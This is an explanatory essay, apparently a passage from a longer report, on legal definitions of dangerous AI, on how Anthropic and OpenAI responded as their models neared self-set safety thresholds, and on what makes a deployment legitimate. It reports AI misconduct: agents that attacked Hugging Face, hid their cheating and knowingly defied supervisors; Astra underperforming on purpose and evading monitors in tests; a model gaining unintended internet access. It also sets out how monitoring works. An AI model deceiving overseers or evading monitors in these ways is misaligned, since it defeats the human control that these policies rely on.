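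The deception trait seems just as easy to meet. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so it would be hard to argue that they lacked the capacity to deceive. The trait might also cover a poker program that bluffs, if the bill's wording is as broad as Roll Call's summary of it.

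The objection is therefore largely right about what the list covers. It matters more because the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A Northlake manager who has read the bill and knows that Heron writes much of its successor's code couldn't easily plead ignorance.

Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill wouldn't pause Lapwing or most AI products, which are far below its computing threshold. But it would pause Heron, which is above the threshold and has at least one forbidden trait.

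A better reply is that the bill is meant to cover Heron. In the sponsors' release, Casar says it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Someone who thinks today's models are already dangerous would consider a definition that excluded them all a failure. The release also says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so Northlake might be able to keep a weakened Heron. That could work for knowledge of pathogens, but it would be much harder to remove Heron's skill at AI research without also removing much of the programming skill that many customers pay for.

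Supporters of a wide ban also argue that a ban that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Governments can relax a ban later, but they may get no chance to tighten it. Some people inside the companies find this persuasive. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)).

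The strength of the argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. It also doesn't show that this list is the right one, since a poker program has nothing to do with extinction.

Some people who worry about AI don't support the bill. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", although he found parts of the proposal "defensible", according to RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026). He objects mainly to the US acting alone and permanently, so better wording for the traits wouldn't satisfy him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

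In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, because the present bill uses the term once without defining it. Congress could define it as an AI system designing and training its successor with no human researcher involved. That definition would leave Heron legal, since people still direct its work. Northlake could keep Heron's successor legal too by paying one researcher to approve whatever it proposed.

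### Lists and general tests

A law that bans something dangerous can list its known forms, describe it in general terms, or do both. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, does both, and uses the list and the general description for different purposes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine legally, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon, even though it is on none of the treaty's lists.

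Governments use the lists, known as schedules, to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to decide where to look. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. A factory may make thiodiglycol but must declare it above a certain quantity.

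The general test covers chemicals that the lists miss. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy. No schedule listed Novichoks at the time, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year.

Like the treaty, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a list with a general test and uses the word "precursor". But the treaty lets a chemical precursor with a peaceful use stay legal under supervision, while the Act bans any AI system with a precursor trait. Congress could copy the treaty more closely by banning only systems that meet the general test and using the list to decide which systems must be declared and inspected. Northlake would then have to declare Heron, and perhaps Lapwing, and could not build Osprey.

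This would answer most of Reason's objection. Supporters of the bill might still reply that if Heron can help build Osprey within a few months, inspecting Heron isn't enough.

The treaty's general test is harder to copy for AI than its lists, because it depends on what people intend. Northlake doesn't intend Osprey to disempower anyone, but it may sincerely want to cure diseases and still build a system it can't control. A general test for AI therefore has to depend on what the system could do, whatever its owner intends. Inspectors would also find this harder to check than a stock of chemical weapons, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

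### A bright line and a presumption

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, specifies in advance exactly what the law forbids. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires someone to judge each case. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations is a rule, while "able to disempower humanity" is a standard.

Standards often suit rare events, because writing detailed rules for something that may never happen takes a lot of work. But courts usually apply standards after the event, which is too late for Osprey. An official body would have to apply the standard before anyone built or deployed the system. The Sanders–Casar bill partly provides for this, because advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended. However, the bill also includes prison sentences, and American courts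 can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The phrase "most domains" would invite that challenge.

The draft agreement's rule is easy to apply in advance but very strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the limit, although they were only near the frontier when the draft appeared.

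The agreement also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips (or their equivalent in other chips) outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 Nvidia H100s cost about $500,000. A rough calculation shows how this supports the limit on training. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10^24 operations in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 62.5 million seconds

or about two years. They would pass 10^22, the point at which a developer needs approval, in about a week. The chip rule therefore makes a forbidden run very slow, but a small group could still do a run that needed approval without asking for it.

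A fixed limit on training computation becomes less suitable as methods improve. Suppose Northlake discovers a way to train Osprey with 9 × 10^23 operations. The run would still need approval, but the limit would no longer forbid it. Scher and colleagues expect such progress, so their agreement allows the thresholds to change and also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence. The research restriction is itself a standard. Somebody would have to decide whether scientists may work on a technique that halves the computation needed to train a medical model, since it may do the same for Osprey. The fixed limit stays useful only if such decisions are made well.

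The draft agreement also presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Other countries need to show only how large a run was and that nobody had authorised it, not what it was for. Without this presumption, if inspectors found a secret run of 5 × 10^24 operations, the country responsible could say it was building a weather model, and it might take months to prove otherwise.

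The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats quantity as evidence. A government with 200 tonnes of a nerve agent can't plausibly say it is for medical research. The inference is weaker for AI because large training runs, unlike large stocks of nerve agent, have many ordinary commercial uses. The presumption could therefore be wrong about a particular project, and the coalition might respond with sanctions or by disrupting the work. An honest developer could avoid most of this danger by keeping its runs small or by asking first. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

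### The contract that defined AGI

The best-known attempt to give such a definition legal force was in a business contract. For years, under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, a lower bar than superintelligence. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the AGI clause through the companies' statements.

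When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is reasonable as a statement of a company's aims, but it would be hard to apply in a dispute over billions of dollars. Heron is far from meeting it if "work" includes nursing and plumbing, but might be close if "work" means work at a computer. Lawyers could also disagree about what counts as "most".

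In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI more concretely, as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The definition suited its purpose because it kept Microsoft's rights in place until OpenAI could pay its investors.

This definition would work badly in a safety law. Lapwing can't hold a conversation, but if OpenAI owned it and it could design enough profitable drugs, it would count as general intelligence. Osprey would probably count too, but for its earning power rather than its ability to resist being shut down.

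The companies also had to agree on who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, since that would free it from some of Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft had an incentive to deny it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). This addressed the conflict of interest, but the panel still needed a definition of AGI to apply.

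The same deal made the panel's decision matter less. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

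Two months later they seem to have dropped the clause. Under terms announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The companies may have had purely commercial reasons for the change, so it doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable.

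Fixed dates work well for Microsoft and OpenAI, which mainly need to know who gets paid and until when. But regulators can't replace a definition of dangerous AI with a date, because they don't know when Northlake will finish Osprey.

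## What happened when companies reached their own thresholds?

A company's safety policy has to work whenever a dangerous model arrives, so it can't substitute a date for its thresholds, as Microsoft and OpenAI could for their definition of AGI. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had models at or near thresholds they had set in advance. Their responses are some of the best evidence on whether such promises bind the companies that make them.

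### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to stronger models, such as ones that could help people with modest skills and resources make biological weapons. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to need the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes the company's description of this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

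Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it didn't yet know what such models would need.

The detailed part of Anthropic's policy led the company to build classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and to activate its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Explaining its later changes, Anthropic (2026) says the policy helped make safeguards a requirement for launching a model and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

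Anthropic also loosened some terms. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, required only more testing. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late that year, and that some tests hadn't used standard techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

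In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of people that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the model. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that would-be attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than from an employee who stole it. This may well be right, but Anthropic had just relaxed the standard it met.

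### Telling whether a model has crossed

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies ended it had stronger models.

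Suppose Northlake recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and gives half of them access to Heron. After eight months, six of the 20 with Heron have completed a practice task, compared with four of the 20 without it. Chance could easily explain that gap. Meanwhile, Northlake has built Heron's successor, which nobody has tried in a laboratory.

Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards even when the case was unclear. Google DeepMind accounts for the same problem by setting early-warning levels below its framework's thresholds. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for cyberattacks but not the threshold.

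Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI research. Under its policy in 2025, a model crossed this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling out that level of ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its strongest models.

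Two weeks later Anthropic replaced that threshold. A model would reach the new one if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, which had previously defined a higher level.

### Version 3.0

The new threshold was part of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026. In that version, the company no longer promised to pause on its own whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite.

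Anthropic's main reason was the deployment problem. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called one of them, security meant to stop the most capable government hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic had expected governments to step in as models became more dangerous, but competitiveness had become the priority in Washington. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the point of the policy.

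Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because admitting that it had could have cost the company a great deal of money or forced it to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or adopt stronger ones. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer be able to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing the model. Its own commitments at that level are weaker, such as running ambitious research projects on security.

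Anthropic also began to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, giving its overall assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. The reports include models used only inside the company if they add significant risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals. Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress on them. By early April it had met two of the goals, launching the security projects and finishing an internal report.

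### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky expects some people to be upset. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had already said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

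Critics complain that Anthropic encouraged this impression. Williams and Freund write that many people seem to have thought the promise was binding, and that the company failed to correct them. Anthropic had also broadened its warning that it might loosen its restrictions. In 2023 it reserved the right to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who trusted the company because of the 2023 text had been promised much more than remained in the 2025 text.

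The charge is fair in the everyday sense, although Anthropic didn't break the policy's own rules, which gave it the right to amend the policy. A promise to stop matters most when stopping becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected that to happen. It said so openly and kept the protections it already had.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer this last option because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

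They still think something is lost, because a pause by a leading company would have been a costly and credible warning to governments. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment won't get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will retreat too, without writing similar reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that it is doing too little to get stronger regulation, given its own argument that only collective action will work.

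### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their duties depend on what rivals do, but in different ways. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the company's earlier policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Situation | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic since February 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, and would press the US government to act. | It keeps its basic protections but isn't bound by its recommendations to the industry. | It may lower its requirements if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. |
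| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | It keeps its full safeguards or pauses. | It matches or exceeds them, and delays until it can. | It keeps its full safeguards. |
| The company is clearly ahead | It keeps its full safeguards or pauses. | It delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. | It keeps its full safeguards. |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research. Even if Anthropic had such a model, neither promise would require it to wait if one careless rival were three months behind, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and not all of its rivals would have strong safeguards. This is the situation that worries people who fear a race. It is also the most likely one, since Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months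 apart.

OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper because it limits how far the company can lower its standards. But it still allows OpenAI to respond to one careless developer by becoming somewhat less careful itself, and OpenAI judges whether this makes the world meaningfully more dangerous.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had rewritten it four times by July 2026. In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause.

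Doubling is demanding here because it means fitting two normal years of growth into one. If developers normally triple their computing power in a year and also become three times as efficient at using it, their effective resources grow ninefold. At double speed, those resources would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The July version also settles a case that the earlier wording left open. Suppose Heron can do everything a junior researcher does. Northlake's effective resources still grow ninefold a year, as before, but without Heron they would have grown only threefold because the easy improvements have run out. Progress is therefore twice as fast as it would have been without Heron. Heron crosses the threshold under the 2025 wording because it can replace a junior researcher, but not under the July 2026 wording, because progress overall hasn't sped up. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold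 is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

The doubled rate of improvement that METR estimated for Anthropic's models in November 2026 comes close to meeting the reworded threshold. But METR measured well-specified tasks, and the threshold concerns AI capabilities in general. If Anthropic decided it had crossed the threshold, its clauses about competitors would start to matter.

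That same month, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It paused on its own, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. The policy doesn't seem to have required this, although since April it had stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause. Amodei described Anthropic's steps that month as voluntary. He also makes an if-then commitment that depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, writing that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

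### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI reached one of its thresholds more visibly. Its April 2025 framework sets a High and a Critical level for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks, so it needed safeguards against misuse before releasing the model and against the model's own misbehaviour before staff used it on a large scale. When the framework came out, a critic had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High standard was "super vague" about how much assurance would be enough.

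A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the right tools, it can find flaws that a program's makers don't know about, and build working attacks on them, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework does not list safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified some. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

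This placeholder was strict, but OpenAI could easily end the halt by writing the missing standard. The first version, from December 2023, had different rules. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release only models it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards, and could continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower.

### Four weeks with Astra

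On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps, including a pause on any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Although OpenAI's framework used the word "halt", Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow down Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework.

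Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work with Astra.

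OpenAI had also widened its monitoring. If an automated system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the model unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company said it would add these measures to its framework.

The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra went on general release two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

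OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives fairly detailed evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. This is still somewhat less than "many" critical systems, so OpenAI may have erred on the side of caution.

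The evidence for the safeguards is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's refusals, whereas Northlake's target in the biological example was one attacker in 2,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI also has other safeguards, including classifiers and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber features. But OpenAI published no target for all its safeguards combined.

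OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models very hard hacking problems and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. The results still make Astra's good behaviour in other tests a little less reassuring, because safety tests and monitoring both depend on models not hiding what they are doing.

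### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

| Framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. | It tightened security before it was sure that Astra was Critical. | Yes |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical. | It rated Astra Critical without an update. | No, though the text calls this an expectation |
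| Halt development until it has specified safeguards for Critical models. | It paused work that didn't meet its new security rules and continued the rest. | Disputable |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development and before release. | It judged its own safeguards sufficient. | Yes, in OpenAI's judgment |

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because it had no standard for Critical models. On a looser reading, it had to halt only once a model had definitely reached Critical, and by 1 September it had worked out what protections it wanted. The looser reading fits the text, but it gives a company a reason to delay deciding whether a model is Critical. OpenAI did better than the looser reading required, because it restricted work on Astra while it was still unsure.

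Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them instead of settling them in advance. The group also notes that OpenAI had promised to review the document at least once a year, yet after 17 months the text still didn't reflect the company's new corporate structure. At the end of September, nearly four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

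The improvising can be defended, because nobody knew in April 2025 that AI agents would escape through an overlooked gap in a test environment. A standard written then might have missed the protections that mattered most in August 2026. But OpenAI could still have written a draft in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High.

### How big were the pauses?

The table lists the main pauses that the two companies announced between August and November 2026.

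| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's early test results |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | A model in training got limited internet access |
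| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base | Poor results in tests of honesty and of staying within a task's limits |
| Anthropic's training of its next model | At least six weeks | Safety concerns |

Only the first two had much to do with a threshold, and smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold. The September pause was a response to an accident. The model had exploited a mistake in the network's settings, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

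GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The framework lists a lack of deception as something that can help show a powerful model is safe, so the framework may have played a part in the decision to hold the model back. But according to Zvi, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers lost one upgrade in a very fast series.

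These pauses lasted days or weeks, short enough that a company could take any of them and still compete. They are poor evidence of what a company would do if safety required a year-long pause.

OpenAI's board safety committee may have caused other delays. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that besides the two delays it formally requested, the committee often asked for more information before a final review, which also held models up. He said the company hadn't resisted. This is the clearest sign that someone other than OpenAI's executives can slow a release. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether a threshold was the reason. Not For Private Gain says the members are part-time, and it found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work.

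### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their promises best where they had written down specific safeguards. Anthropic, for example, built the safeguards that ASL-3 required. The promises failed at the highest levels, for which neither company had specified safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching its highest level, and OpenAI specified safeguards within weeks of reaching its own.

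Detailed promises may be more binding than vague ones, but the detailed promises were also easier to keep. Anthropic says it could meet ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but doubts this would be true of the higher levels. If it had spelled out ASL-4 in 2023, it might still have withdrawn the promise.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's caution in August came from its framework. Astra's test results arrived a few weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and the embarrassment might have led OpenAI to tighten its security even without a framework. OpenAI insisted that the attack wasn't the only reason, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was also short of computing power, so it gave up less by slowing down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI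 stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was so heavily used.

These two companies also had the best-scoring frameworks in the 2025 comparison by Stelling and colleagues. Companies with weaker policies, or none, might cross a similar threshold without telling anyone.

Neither company's toughest promise had much legal force. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain points out that one of those practices is the commitment to stop developing a Critical model. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the commitments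 in the newer document, but the commitment to stop development isn't among them.

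## What makes a decision to deploy legitimate?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to do when their models neared dangerous thresholds. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks anyone who holds power over others must use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures, and have the authority to hold it.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, illustrates the demand for authority with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could tell people when they had been near someone infectious. A central database of contacts would have made the apps more useful to human contact tracers but reduced privacy. The apps couldn't work well without Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but didn't help the tracers. Lazar objects that the companies made a choice that belonged to the health authorities of democracies. He sets aside whether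 they struck the right balance.

Good procedures don't supply authority either. Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, finds its procedures impeccable and its rulings often reasonable. But the board exists only because Facebook decided it should. (Lazar calls proper procedure "legitimacy" and the right to decide "authority", though most philosophers call the right to decide legitimacy.)

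Even if Northlake's managers are wise and kind and always use Heron well, other people are safe only as long as the managers stay that way. They can't deal with the managers as equals, and they have no say in the rules they live under. Lazar thinks a good enough result can outweigh these objections but can't remove them.

So an aligned model, one that reliably acts on good values, could still lack authority. Alignment helps ensure that a company uses its power for good ends, but it doesn't determine who may choose those ends. Lazar adds that training a model to refuse certain requests is a way of governing the people who make them. When Heron refuses to explain how to pick a lock, it interprets and applies a rule that Northlake made for its users.

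Lazar's strictest demands apply only to governing, and deploying a model isn't always governing. A chemical plant, for example, endangers its neighbours without making rules for them. But few people think the plant's owner should decide alone how much danger the neighbours must accept.

### The publicity requirement

Any reasonably competent member of the community must also be able to find out whether those in power have a right to that power and are following the rules. Lazar (2022) calls this the publicity requirement in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*.

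Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper you didn't drop. You have some reason to obey if the stranger is a constable, but you can't tell whether they are. He concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority, even though the residents wanted to.

He also compares authority with consent. Consent counts for little if the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Others also need to be able to see that the person has given consent and hasn't withdrawn it. A public that doesn't know what a developer is deploying can't meaningfully authorise it or withdraw its approval later.

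AI makes all this harder because companies keep much of their work secret, their products have too many layers for one person to follow, and even experts can't fully explain what a trained model has learned. Lazar doesn't think citizens need to understand every calculation. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent out thousands of demands to repay supposedly overpaid welfare money. A lawsuit revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. The public could understand that without knowing about neural networks. Northlake could likewise publish who approved Heron's release, under what rule, on what evidence, and who could have refused, without revealing a weakness that would help an attacker.

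Lazar accepts that a patient might prefer a drug that works to one that somebody can explain, since trials can measure whether the drug works and doctors usually want what their patients want. But a developer deciding whether to deploy an AI system can't run a trial of a worldwide catastrophe, and it makes money if it decides to deploy.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri instead defines power as legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. Social media companies gave far more people a way to speak, yet users still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Suppose Northlake hides a failed safety test and 80% of Arden's people support Heron's release. The release is legitimate by Abiri's definition, at least until the truth comes out, but not by Lazar's, because nobody could have found out about the failed test.

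Lazar's test is better for judging whether a decision is rightful, since a successful lie shouldn't make it so, while Abiri's is better for predicting whether people will tolerate the decision. Both agree that a company can't give itself a public mandate by copying a court's procedures. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the "constitution" Anthropic publishes for Claude tells people what the rules are but doesn't make the company accountable to the public.

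### Seven possible conditions

A legitimate deployment might have to meet some or all of the conditions below.

| Condition | What Northlake must show before it deploys Heron | Process or outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | No law forbids the deployment. | Process |
| Consent | The people it endangers have agreed. | Process |
| Democratic authorisation | A body that answers to voters has approved it. | Process |
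| No conflicts of interest | Those who decide don't stand to gain from the answer. | Process |
| Fair benefits | Those who bear the risk share the gains. | Outcome |
| Reversibility | Somebody can undo it if it goes wrong. | Mostly outcome |
| Limited power | Northlake won't end up able to overrule everyone else. | Mostly outcome |

Legal permission is the easiest condition for legitimacy to check, but the law may be out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could reportedly find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a small group that ran critical infrastructure. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone. If legality were enough, that reckless release would have been as legitimate as the limited one.

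Lack of consent is a common complaint. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without it. But if everyone at risk had to agree, one person could block a release that everyone else wants, and someone who is ill and hopes for a cure could refuse to consent to the delay. People tolerate drivers endangering pedestrians without their consent because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and a public body sets the rules.

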